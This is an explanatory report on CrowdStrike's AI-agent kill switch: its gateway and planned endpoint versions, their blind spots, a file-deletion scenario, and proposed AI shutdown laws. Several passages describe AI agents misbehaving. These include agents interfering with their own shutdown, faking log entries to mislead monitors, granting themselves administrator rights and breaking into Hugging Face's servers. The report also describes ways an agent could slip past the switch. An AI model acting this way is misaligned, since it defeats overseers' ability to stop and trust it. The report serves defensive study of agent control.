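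CrowdStrike's own descriptions of the switch differ. In its blog post on the switch, CrowdStrike described quick control over model access and a foundation for later containment, which agrees with EconoTimes. The product page, CrowdStrike's *Falcon Guardian*, also agreed as it stood on 28 November. It described a switch that cuts off "designated AI models and providers" at the gateway, with cutoffs by type of agent "coming soon". But on a page of autumn release highlights, which was online in early December, CrowdStrike wrote that the switch uses the Falcon sensor and "terminates malicious agents in real time". In a notice at the foot of that page, CrowdStrike warns that the page may discuss unreleased features and advises customers to base purchases on what is currently available.

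| Source | Date | What the switch does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slashdot, quoting the press release | 3 November | Ends the agent where it runs, blocks its relaunch, cuts its access to the company network | Mixes "can" and "will" |
| EconoTimes | 3 November | Blocks an agent's access to its models through a gateway | Available; endpoint termination planned, no date |
| CrowdStrike, blog post | Updated 4 November | Gives quick control over access to models | Introduced as a foundation for wider containment |
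| CrowdStrike, product page | 28 November | Cuts off chosen models and providers at the gateway | Available; cut by agent type "coming soon" |
| CrowdStrike, release highlights | Early December | Ends the agent through the Falcon sensor and stops it running again across the organisation | Present tense, with a notice about unreleased features |

CrowdStrike was therefore selling the gateway version of the kill switch from 3 November, and it was still the only version on the product page in late November. CrowdStrike may have released endpoint termination in the days after that. More likely, the highlights page describes how the switch will work when finished, since it lists endpoint termination among the Barcelona announcements, next to features that depend on purchases CrowdStrike had not yet completed. A customer buying Guardian for endpoint termination would need to ask CrowdStrike for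 a written release date.

Press coverage made the distinction harder to see. 杨 (2026) retold a CNBC report for the Chinese news site DoNews in *CrowdStrike 宣称能立即阻止失控 AI 智能体*, listing all three powers and saying the feature was available the same day. The French site Developpez listed the same three in *La société de cybersécurité CrowdStrike a lancé un « kill switch » d'urgence*.

The missing part matters less than it might seem, because Falcon customers already had most of the pieces. The sensor could end a process and isolate a computer before November, and Guardian could forbid a supported type of agent. A security team could combine these by hand to get roughly what CrowdStrike promises in the press release. The finished switch would combine them into one action that applies across the company. This would save time in an emergency, and the analyst would not have to work out which of the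 hundreds of processes on a laptop belong to the agent.

The gateway was new, and CrowdStrike released it on schedule. EconoTimes reported that Guardian customers get it at no separate charge, though the announcement did not include a price for Guardian. Customers who already use a partner's gateway may not need CrowdStrike's. But CrowdStrike built its earlier partner connections to inspect prompts, so these customers would need to confirm that their gateway also works with the kill switch.

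### From the alert to the decision

The switch is used after something has drawn attention to an agent. Guardian can raise an alert when its detection models recognise an attack, when a hook catches a forbidden tool call, or when the sensor records a suspicious command. CrowdStrike's highlights page also describes alerts about unusual behaviour that breaks no rule as a working feature, but its product page lists them as "coming soon".

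Analysts need more than an alert to decide whether to shut down an agent. According to the highlights page, CrowdStrike's AI agents can now investigate alerts about rogue agents before an analyst looks at them. A rogue agent's risk also counts towards the risk scores of its owner and computer. For example, an analyst might learn that an agent deleting files belongs to a programmer whose account showed a strange login that morning, which would make a hijacking more likely than a fault.

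CrowdStrike then leaves the decision to a person, specifying in its press release that "an authorized administrator triggers the action". This keeps a false alarm from stopping legitimate work, but it takes time. *CrowdStrike представила інструмент AI Kill Switch для блокування автономних AI-агентів* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian computer magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, argues that agents act too fast for analysts to respond by hand, and presents the switch as the answer. A person still has to press the switch, though, so it can shorten the time between deciding to cut off the agent and doing so, but not the time needed to notice the problem and decide.

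A company can reduce that delay by deciding in advance who may use the switch, making sure one of them is on duty at night, and agreeing which kinds of alert justify using it without further discussion. A control that works in seconds won't help much if the administrator first has to phone the head of the billing department.

### How the gateway enforces the cut

When the administrator uses the switch, the Falcon platform instructs the connected gateways to block access to the model. The provider's service keeps running for its other customers. The agent program receives a refusal instead of the next tool call. It may retry a few times and then show the programmer an error message.

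The model provider requires a key with each request. If only the gateway has the company's key, a programmer can't restore an agent that has been cut off by changing the address in its settings. A programmer with a personal account at the same provider might be able to, unless the company also blocks direct connections to the provider.

Every use of the switch is recorded in an audit trail, according to the press release. To be useful, the record should show who cut off access, when, and to which models. People who lose access will ask for these details, and after a false alarm the company will want to know how the mistake happened. A gateway that logs refused requests could add evidence about the agent, because each request contains the text the agent was trying to send to the model, including the results of its latest commands.

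### Restoring access

The product page describes how to cut off an agent but not how staff reverse it. With a gateway, the basic step is to remove the block so that requests go through again. The risk comes from whatever is still waiting behind the block.

An agent program that has lost access to its model may still be open on the laptop, with the whole conversation in memory. If a hidden instruction on a web page caused the trouble, the conversation includes that instruction. Once access returns, if the programmer types "continue", the program will send the instruction to the model again. Staff should therefore close the old session before they lift the block, then restart the agent with a clean session. Ending the process doesn't entirely remove the problem, because many coding agents save their sessions to disk so that users can resume them.

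Staff also need to have fixed the cause, which OpenAI had not fully done when it restarted its tests in July.

### Ending a process and cutting off its model

Ending the agent's process stops the agent whatever it is doing and whichever model it uses, including one running on the laptop. But the commands it has started are separate processes, and some of them can keep running after the agent stops unless the security software ends them too.

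Cutting off the model prevents new tool calls but doesn't cancel earlier ones. A model can return several tool calls in one reply, and the agent program may work through all of them before it contacts the model again, so other commands may be waiting behind the one already running.

The slower method has some advantages. Killing a process in the middle of a change can leave a file half written or a database inconsistent, whereas an agent that loses access to its model at least finishes the command it has begun. Blocking the model at the gateway also stops any subagents to which a coding agent has delegated parts of its task, without anyone having to find them. A restarted agent can't resume work while the model stays blocked.

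Another weakness is that some agent programs let users choose among several models, or switch automatically when one doesn't answer. If an administrator blocks only one of a provider's models, such an agent may continue with another within seconds.

### A coding agent that deletes files

Suppose the insurance company's programmer asks the coding agent to free space on a laptop. The agent mistakes ten folders of project files for old test data and starts to delete them, taking a minute for each. An alert reaches the security team, and two and a half minutes after the first deletion began, an administrator decides to stop the agent.

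The outcome depends on how the agent is deleting the folders. It may delete them one by one, calling the model for the next step after each. Or it may have written a short script that deletes all ten and started it with a single command, as coding agents often do for repetitive work.

| Type of cut | Folders lost, one command each | Folders lost, one script | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
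| Blocking the model at the gateway | 3 | 10 | Everyone who uses that model through the gateway |
| Ending the agent and its commands | 2½ | 2½ | Nobody |
| Ending the agent but not its commands | 3 | 10 | Nobody |
| Isolating the laptop from the network | 3 | 10 | The programmer, who can't work online |

If the agent deletes each folder with a separate command, cutting off the model at the gateway works nearly as well as ending the processes. The third folder's deletion finishes, but the gateway then blocks the agent program's request to the model for the next step, so the other seven folders remain.

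With the script, cutting the model off at the gateway saves none of the remaining folders, because the laptop can delete them without further output from the model. The cut affects the agent program only when it tries to report that the job is done. Ending the agent program alone can also fail if the script keeps running without it.

Isolating the laptop doesn't help here because the files are on its own disk. If they were on a shared company drive, isolation would stop the deletion immediately, and it would be the best choice for a team that couldn't tell which process was responsible. It would also be the right choice if the agent were uploading the files instead of deleting them.

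The missing endpoint feature matters because of the script. The switch that CrowdStrike sold in November suits an agent that does harm in many small steps, each chosen by the model. Stopping one large destructive command that an agent has already started still requires the sensor's older controls. In either case, restoring a deleted folder requires a backup.

### What everyone else loses

The last column of the table shows the main drawback of the gateway version. According to the product page, an administrator chooses which models and providers to cut off, not which agents. At the insurance company, the programmers' coding agents might use the same model as the program that summarises claims letters and the assistant that answers customers on the website. If all three go through the gateway, blocking the model to stop one laptop stops all of them. If the security team's own investigation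 tools use that model, the team loses those too, when it needs them.

Blocking a single model disrupts less of the company's other work but lets the agent switch to another model, which an administrator can prevent by blocking the whole provider, at the expense of more disruption. Компьютерное Обозрение warns that cutting off an agent that runs payments or a supply chain could bring the business to a halt. An administrator who knows this will hesitate while the agent keeps running.

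EconoTimes and Компьютерное Обозрение both describe the switch as cutting off an agent's access, which sounds more precise than the product page's description. The descriptions may be compatible. Many gateways can give each application its own key, and a company that has set up its agents this way might be able to block one application while serving the rest. But the product page mentions only blocking by agent type, which would be fairly broad. Blocking Claude Code because of a fault on one laptop would not affect the claims letters or the website, but it would cut off every programmer who uses Claude Code.

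JetStream advertises a switch that stops a single agent, and CrowdStrike is putting together some of what it would need to do the same. According to the highlights page, CrowdStrike's identity service for agents now works with the gateway to control which company resources each agent can reach. A gateway that can tell agents apart this way could in principle also block just one of them from using the model.

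CrowdStrike already offers finer control over the agents that customers run on its own platform to sort alerts and investigate break-ins. Analysts can pause or stop an agent mid-task, require approval before it uses a sensitive tool, and halt its spending. These controls are easier to build because CrowdStrike operates the program that carries out each step, so it can stop an agent between steps without touching its model or ending a process. For Claude Code or Codex, that program belongs to another company, so CrowdStrike has to control those agents from outside the program or through whatever hooks the maker provides.

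### Agents outside the switch's reach

Blocking agents at the gateway would cover a different set of agents from the planned termination on endpoints. The gateway can block any agent whose traffic passes through it, whatever computer the agent runs on. CrowdStrike advertises the gateway for "managed and unmanaged devices", so it can block an agent on a contractor's laptop that has no Falcon sensor, provided the agent is set up to use the gateway. It can't block an agent that contacts its model directly or runs one locally.

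Endpoint termination, by contrast, would work on an agent with a local model or a private account, but only if the computer had a sensor and the software recognised the agent. In late November, CrowdStrike had not yet extended Guardian's agent discovery to Linux, cloud workloads or managed AI platforms. Many companies run their own agents on Linux servers in the cloud, so the gateway was the more important control for those agents.

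The switch may miss agents inside rented web applications. The application's owner runs the agent and pays for the model, so the traffic doesn't pass through the customer's gateway or laptops. To cover these agents, CrowdStrike plans to extend the switch to three of its other products, according to Компьютерное Обозрение. Its identity software would revoke an agent's access rights, Falcon Shield would act inside web applications, and its Seraphic browser would end sessions there. These steps would stop the agent from using company data even if it kept running.

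### Claude Cowork

George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's founder and chief executive, has cited Claude Cowork as evidence that customers want this kind of control. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work, such as preparing reports and spreadsheets from files on an employee's computer. According to 杨, citing CNBC, Kurtz said that companies had asked Anthropic for CrowdStrike's protection before they would deploy Cowork. He considers it significant that customers won't deploy AI without CrowdStrike.

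Some customers plausibly asked. Cowork brings agents to people who don't write software, and an accountant is less likely than a programmer to notice that a command is about to delete the wrong folder. But Kurtz didn't name any customers or say how many had asked, and he was promoting his company's product.

The integration was also incomplete in early December, when CrowdStrike still marked its controls inside Cowork as "coming soon". Until they arrive, customers can't rely on Guardian to block individual tool calls in Cowork. The sensor can still record what happens on the computer, and the switch can cut Cowork off from its model if the customer sends Cowork's traffic through a connected gateway.

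### Kurtz's case for the switch

Kurtz told CNBC that everyone was building AI agents but nobody had a button to turn them off, and now they did. He was wrong about the market, since Okta, ServiceNow, JetStream and Straiker had all announced such controls earlier in the year. His claim was more accurate about CrowdStrike's own products. In September the company argued that "governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion", according to EconoTimes' *Falcon Guardian Adds Runtime Controls to CrowdStrike’s AI Security Tools* (2026), and its product chief conceded at the time that it had no kill switch.

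He argued more broadly that security companies used to keep outsiders from getting in, and now also have to make sure that the AI systems a company has chosen to run stay within limits. He compared the switch to an airbag, which carmakers fit even though they design the car to drive safely. Likewise, he argued, a company should be able to shut down an agent that exceeds its limits, however carefully its developers built it.

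The airbag comparison supports having a second layer of protection, but it makes the product seem faster and more automatic than it is. An airbag inflates by itself within a fraction of a second, whereas an administrator, who may not be available, has to activate CrowdStrike's switch. Компьютерное Обозрение likens the switch to a circuit breaker, which is closer to how the November version works because a breaker also cuts the supply and leaves the appliance in place. But a breaker trips automatically and usually cuts only one circuit. Blocking a model that the whole company uses affects everyone who relies on it, even if only one agent is at fault.

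In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the call. Kurtz replied that slowing down would not remove existing risks, and that companies running autonomous systems would still need protection. He is right about the agents already in use, but a switch in a customer's gateway does not affect what the labs train next, so a company could buy one and still favour a slowdown.

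He called keeping agents safe a huge market opportunity for CrowdStrike. According to Компьютерное Обозрение, the company has an advantage because it can sell the new control to customers who already have its sensor, without asking them to install anything else. That will be true of endpoint termination, but the control that went on sale in November works only where a company has routed its AI traffic through a gateway. Customers without a gateway have to set one up first.

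## What the switch can and cannot stop

Analysts who looked at the switch after its launch thought it useful but limited. Apeksha Kaushik of the research firm Gartner told the trade publication CSO Online that companies should see it as "an emergency brake, not a rewind button". She said its effectiveness would depend on how quickly someone detects abnormal behaviour, which environments the switch covers, and whether the agent or the security software is compromised.

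### What a stop leaves behind

A stop may prevent further actions, Kaushik said, but it might not reverse what the agent has already done: data it has accessed, systems it has changed, messages it has sent and transactions it has started. Some of these are easier to repair than others. Suppose the insurance company also has an agent that settles small claims. Staff can restore a changed customer record from a backup, and the bank may be able to recall a recent payment. The company can't unsend a letter that wrongly refuses a claim, but it can send a correction. If the agent has sent medical records to a stranger, the company can never be sure of getting every copy back.

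A stop can also cause new errors. The claims agent might pay a customer and then, as a separate action, mark the claim as paid. If an administrator stops it between the two, the claim still looks unpaid, and an employee or a restarted agent may pay it again. Guardian's Agent Graph should help staff see exactly how far a supported agent got, but they would still have to check the payment system itself.

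### How much an agent does before someone stops it

An agent that performs one action every 5 seconds performs 12 a minute. If monitoring software flags it after 2 minutes and a person stops it 10 minutes later, it will have performed 144 actions, 120 of them after the alert.

| Case | Start to alert | Alert to stop | Actions taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 2 minutes | 10 minutes | 144 |
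| Alert comes twice as fast | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 132 |
| Person acts twice as fast | 2 minutes | 5 minutes | 84 |
| Software stops the agent at the alert | 2 minutes | None | 24 |

Here, most of the avoidable harm happens while people are deciding. The speed of the switch hardly matters, because a gateway that takes ten seconds to apply the block instead of one allows only about two more actions. But if the alert came after three hours, the agent would already have taken 2,160 actions, and deciding faster would prevent little of the harm.

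The number of actions is also only a rough guide to the damage. In the ServiceNow chief executive's story, an agent deleted a production database in nine seconds, enough time for one or two actions at this pace. Another agent might search a document store 144 times and do no harm.

CrowdStrike addresses slow detection with automatic blocking and outside help. In its September launch post, it promised that Guardian could automatically block malicious agent behaviour. For customers who also buy its threat-hunting service, CrowdStrike's staff look for signs of manipulated agents around the clock. With a further service, Falcon Complete, its analysts also respond to what they find. This could help a small security team most at night. But the customer would have to decide in advance whether the analysts may cut off an agent without asking, because phoning for permission would use up much of the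 time saved.

George Kurtz's argument for speed is hard to reconcile with a switch that a person must operate. In September he said that what CrowdStrike used to call machine speed was "human speed with better tools", according to CRN's *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*. He was talking about attackers, but a hijacked agent works just as fast.

### Human approval or automatic stopping

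CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told CNBC that a person must decide both to cut an agent off and to restore its access. He called the choice of whether to kill an agent "very binary" (Subin, 2026, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*).

In CrowdStrike's own hacking tests, an agent that attempts a sensitive operation has to wait for a person's approval, and the software refuses the request if nobody answers, according to the company's *Secure Agent Harness Execution*. With the kill switch, by contrast, an agent keeps running if nobody answers the alert. Asking for approval first avoids the 120 actions in the example, but it slows down every agent that needs permission, and CrowdStrike warns that people may start approving requests by reflex.

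Stopping agents automatically would remove the delay but cause more mistaken stops. It is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the share of alarms that are real, *D* is the damage an immediate stop prevents in a real case, and *C* is the harm done by stopping a useful agent by mistake. This is the same as *p* being greater than *C* / (*C* + *D*).

Suppose, using invented amounts, that waiting ten minutes in a real incident costs the insurance company $50,000 on average, while wrongly stopping one coding agent costs $2,000 in lost work. Automatic stopping then saves money if more than about 4% of alarms are real. But if the company can stop that agent only by blocking a model that the claims program and the website also use, a mistake might cost $50,000 as well, and more than half the alarms would have to be real. The November version of CrowdStrike's switch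 blocks whole models and providers, so leaving the decision to a person is reasonable for now.

If the switch often stops agents mid-job by mistake, programmers may turn to personal accounts that bypass the gateway, leaving the company with less control than before.

A mistaken stop does less harm when the switch is more precise. MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business applications, offers a kill switch that can stop a single request, one session, one copy of an agent or a customer's entire installation. It advertises that staff can contain one rogue agent while twelve others keep running. A company could more safely automate a stop that affects only one agent, provided its software has identified the right one.

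An automatic kill switch can still be slow. Besides the button it showed in May, ServiceNow has a kill switch for agents that start too often because they are misconfigured. According to ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents*, the software reviews the records once a day. By default it only emails a warning, though a customer can have it disable the trigger after sustained breaches. A daily review is adequate for controlling costs but would be far too slow to stop an agent that is deleting files.

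A company could also have its software briefly pause an agent when an alert comes in, then ask a person to confirm or lift the pause. OpenAI's new rule for its most severe alerts is a partial version of this, but it gives responders 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, and the agent in the example could take another 360 actions in that time.

### Which agents it covers

Of Kaushik's conditions, CrowdStrike has done least to meet the one about coverage. Its agent discovery has gaps on Linux and in the cloud, and in late November it still listed Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, as "coming soon". The gateway may be able to cut off agents in these places, but staff first have to know that the agents exist.

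Critics cited by Subin doubt that anyone can build an emergency stop that works across many systems, data centres and complex models. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) likewise reported that powerful AI runs on many computers at once, so there is "no single plug to pull". This objection is stronger against shutting down an AI system everywhere than against CrowdStrike's narrower task. A company that sends all its agents' traffic through one gateway has something like a plug for those agents. The objection still applies to agents that employees run on their own accounts or inside rented web applications.

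### A compromised agent or security system

Cutting off the model works even if an attacker controls the agent, because the gateway enforces the block without the agent's cooperation. In its own tests, CrowdStrike likewise treats agents as untrusted code and enforces limits from outside them. AI models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, which is another reason to keep the control out of the agent's reach.

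A compromised agent can still mislead the person deciding whether to use the kill switch, for instance with faked log entries like those METR found in July. On computers with a sensor, an analyst can check the agent's account against the sensor's record of the commands that ran.

A compromised security system is more serious. Someone who took over an administrator's Falcon account might be able to lift a block, or use the switch to cut the whole company off from its AI models. The attacker may not need to be human, since the July agents made themselves administrators on OpenAI's systems. CrowdStrike allows only authorised administrators to use the switch, but that offers little protection once someone has stolen an administrator's login. The audit trail would record the misuse but not prevent it. Companies therefore have good reason to keep agents away from the computers and accounts that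 their staff use to run Falcon.

An agent with enough privileges might also attack the sensor. After CrowdStrike's 2024 outage, Kevin Reed of Acronis, another security vendor, questioned how well CrowdStrike's software protects itself because its driver files were easy to delete, according to Intelligent Tech Channels. The people who deleted those files to repair computers had administrator rights, which a coding agent in an ordinary employee's account would not have.

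### The July break-in as a test case

CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, told SiliconANGLE that Guardian would give real-time visibility of a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face. CrowdStrike sponsored SiliconANGLE's coverage of the September conference. Better visibility might have helped OpenAI, whose staff underestimated the agents' message board. Whether the kill switch would have helped depends on who controlled each part of the incident.

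| Part of the incident | Who controlled it | Could the switch have reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' access to their models | OpenAI | Yes, if the traffic had passed through a connected gateway |
| Commands already running in the sandboxes | OpenAI | Not with the November version; the planned endpoint version might, if the sandboxes had sensors |
| Messages, keys and administrator accounts the agents had left behind | OpenAI | No |
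| Commands running on Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face | Not with the November version; a sensor's older controls might have ended them |
| Exposed passwords and copied code | Hugging Face and its users | No |

Hugging Face could not have stopped the agents with its own gateway, because they were using models on OpenAI's systems. Even if Hugging Face had ended every hostile command on its servers, the agents could have sent new ones until it closed the flaws and replaced the stolen credentials.

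OpenAI could have cut the agents off without CrowdStrike's product, because it could already stop its own tests. Doing so before an agent posted the exposed credentials on 10 July would probably have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI's responders had let an earlier run continue, and a kill switch would have made a difference only if they had judged the situation differently.

OpenAI would also have needed to know which models to block, or else to block them all and interrupt its other work.

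### The July 2024 outage and the risk of central control

A control that acts on many computers at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent customers a routine configuration file with a fault that crashed Windows machines. Faster Than Normal's *8.5 Million Blue Screens* reports an estimated 8.5 million crashed machines and 7,000 grounded flights. Hospitals postponed surgery, and Delta Air Lines later claimed losses of $500 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file the same morning, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

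CrowdStrike's security chief said the trust the company had built over years was "lost in buckets within hours" (Hetzner, 2024, *CrowdStrike CSO blasts own failure as stock plummets*). Security leaders saw no easy fix (Goldman, 2024, *A risky trade-off made CrowdStrike’s outage so devastating*). Security software needs deep access to a computer and quick updates to stop new attacks, but that access and speed can also turn a small error into a large outage. In *Reflections on CrowdStrike*, Gadi Evron of the AI security company Knostic pointed to the danger of running the same software everywhere.

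CrowdStrike responded by promising more testing and by releasing such updates in stages, starting with a small group of machines so that a fault would show up before it reached everyone. It also gave customers more control over when they receive updates. These changes reduce the risk from routine updates but are harder to apply to an emergency stop, because stopping a dangerous agent on a few laptops at first would leave it running on the rest.

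The gateway version carries less risk than the 2024 update. Blocking a model by mistake can halt a lot of work, but it doesn't crash computers, and an administrator can lift the block centrally. Endpoint termination will need more care. A rule that wrongly flagged an ordinary program as a rogue agent could shut it down on every laptop in the company and keep it from restarting.

Buying the switch also increases a customer's reliance on CrowdStrike. NAND Research warned in its note on Guardian that security teams would depend on one vendor for more and more functions. If that vendor's software fails, a company may lose the ability both to see its agents and to stop them. Keeping a separate way to revoke the agents' credentials would reduce this risk.

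### Evidence from use

Analysts told CSO Online that the switch's effectiveness would become clear only after extensive use in live systems. They also said it couldn't secure a company's AI by itself, and that security chiefs would also need tools to find unauthorised agents and monitor running ones. CrowdStrike sells both kinds of tool, so this advice largely matches its own sales pitch.

The three customers quoted on CrowdStrike's late-November product page praise Guardian for showing how employees use AI and for helping to control prompts and protect data. None of them mentions stopping an agent, so their quotes don't provide evidence about the switch either.

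After the 2024 outage, Gartner's Jon Amato recommended that companies set specific quality-testing requirements for any large-scale software they plan to deploy, Intelligent Tech Channels reported. A customer could test the kill switch with a harmless agent that calls the model before each step and writes the time to a file every five seconds. After an administrator uses the switch, the last entry would show when the agent stopped. Repeating the test with a script that writes the entries without calling the model would show what the gateway can't interrupt. Staff could also count the other programs that lose access to their model during the test and time how long it takes to restore them.

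## Shutdown laws compared with a company's own switch

CrowdStrike's switch lets a company stop the agents it uses. Lawmakers have asked for a guaranteed way to stop a powerful AI model itself, on the servers of the company that developed it or sells access to it. California came close to requiring one in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in.

### California's "full shutdown" duty

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, at the end of August 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have needed the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024). The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

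A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all copies and modified versions that the developer controlled. A developer that had released its model weights publicly did not have to stop copies on other people's computers, which it had no way to shut down.

The bill also applied to companies that rent out large computing clusters. If a customer used enough computing power to train such a model, the cluster's operator had to be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. This would have given the state a second way to stop a model if its developer had lost control of it or refused to act.

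However, the developer would have controlled the switch, not an official. Each developer would have had to write a safety protocol stating when it would shut a model down, and to consider whether doing so could disrupt critical infrastructure. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and asked a court for an order. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for repeat violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat.

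Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to selecting models by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill imposed strict standards on even the basic functions of a large model. He did not mention the shutdown duty, so his veto is weak evidence that such a duty is unworkable. His objection to cost thresholds does apply to the federal bill that followed, which also starts at $100 million.

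### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act regulates many systems by how people use them, which is closer to what Newsom wanted. Its human-oversight rule, the European Commission's *Article 14*, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely from their faces. The people overseeing such a system must be able to bring it to a halt in a safe state with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". They must also be able to notice faults, override its output and guard against trusting it too much.

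These overseers usually work for the organisation that uses the system, so Article 14 resembles CrowdStrike's switch more than the American bills. It is stricter, though, because it requires the system to stop in a safe state. The designer of a high-risk system would have to plan for a stop at a bad moment, such as between making a payment and recording it. The programmer's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the rule would not help with the files the agent deletes.

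Article 14 does not apply yet because the EU postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

The EU's nearest equivalent to a shutdown order is *Article 93* of the Act, which lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and the Commission can accept binding commitments from the provider instead. Article 93 contains no emergency procedure, and a model withdrawn from the European market could still run everywhere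 else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June 2026, before Congress considered a law on shutting down AI models, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) attributes the block to the hacking abilities of the models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and calls the use of an export law awkward. Lieu has argued that "emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure" and that the government therefore needs defined thresholds and intermediate steps.

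Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. But the text on Lieu's website is date-stamped 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. The sponsors had therefore written most or all of the bill before they could have known about the incident they later cited in support of it.

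#### Who would have to comply

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a company would have to comply if it met three conditions:

- It operates an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others, for instance as an online service.
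- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The conditions apply to operators as well as developers, so they would cover a cloud company that earned enough from hosting somebody else's model. They would not cover the insurance company, because it does not earn $500 million a year from a model. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would update the definitions every year.

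#### What a company must be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, DHS would have to issue rules requiring these companies to be able to:

- stop inference, which means stopping the model from producing output;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk;
- shut the system down.

Lieu's office says companies would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. But throttling, which means slowing a model down or limiting its use, is not on the mandatory list. It is one of the milder measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules, along with disabling one capability or moving users to an earlier version of the model. The sponsors also left "shut down" undefined, so it is unclear what a company would have to do beyond stopping the model's output and cutting off its users. California's bill was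 clearer because its definition expressly included training.

#### When the government could step in

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. There are four kinds of covered incident: a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down; it conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism; it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage; or its operator loses control of it, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended.

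Only one of the four requires a minimum amount of harm. A coding agent that faked a log entry to hide a command from a monitor, for example, could qualify even if the command did no damage. The order would have to be "proportionate" to the incident, so the Secretary could hardly justify shutting down a whole model over one false entry. Lieu describes shutdown as a last resort, but the bill does not require the Secretary to try milder measures first.

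A company that received an order would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model weights and activity records, and warn users where it could. DHS would then check that it had complied. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

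Penalties would reach $2 million a day for breaking the rules and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company at the $500 million threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so even the lower penalty could exceed that.

The reporting deadline is too long for an emergency power. A company would have 15 days to tell DHS about an incident, whereas California's bill allowed 72 hours. The agents' attack on Hugging Face began and ended within a week. Unless someone else told DHS about such an attack, the department might not be able to order a shutdown until after the damage was done.

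#### Whether it fits the incidents behind it

Lieu's office said the bill addressed the problems behind both the Hugging Face break-in and the export controls on Anthropic's models, but as written it might not apply to either.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in started inside a test and involved an unreleased model. DHS could answer that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of any test, because the bill's definition of red teaming requires a "controlled environment". That argument might work for GPT-5.6 Sol's part of the attack, if OpenAI was selling access to that model, but it would be much harder to apply to the unreleased research model.

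The government was concerned about what Anthropic's models were able to do. An ability to hack is not a covered incident unless the system conceals or uses it, so the Commerce Department might have to use export controls again even after the bill became law.

#### Its chances in Congress

On 30 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Rep. Ted Lieu cited hacks by rogue agents as the reason for urgency in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In November he said Congress could pass the bill in the weeks before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. If it doesn't, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

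That might not be a great setback. Democrats will control the new House, and they have elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-highest post there. Saxena (2026), in *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*, reported on 8 December that Lieu also planned to release a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year. It would set minimum standards that states could strengthen. A competing bill, the FRONTIER Act, originally would have barred states from adding their own audit and incident-reporting duties, both of which were part of SB 1047. One of the act's sponsors has since proposed keeping the more protective state laws, Broadband Breakfast reported.

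### Britain's refusal

In early September 2026, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch on powerful AI systems used in Britain, which they considered a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*). The government rejected the idea on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*).

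The government argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available abroad or if someone developed similar ones there, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This argument is persuasive for attacks from another country, since an agent on a foreign server can operate even if British users have no access to its model. It is less persuasive for dangerous systems that British hospitals or banks use themselves, because a domestic block would at least stop those.

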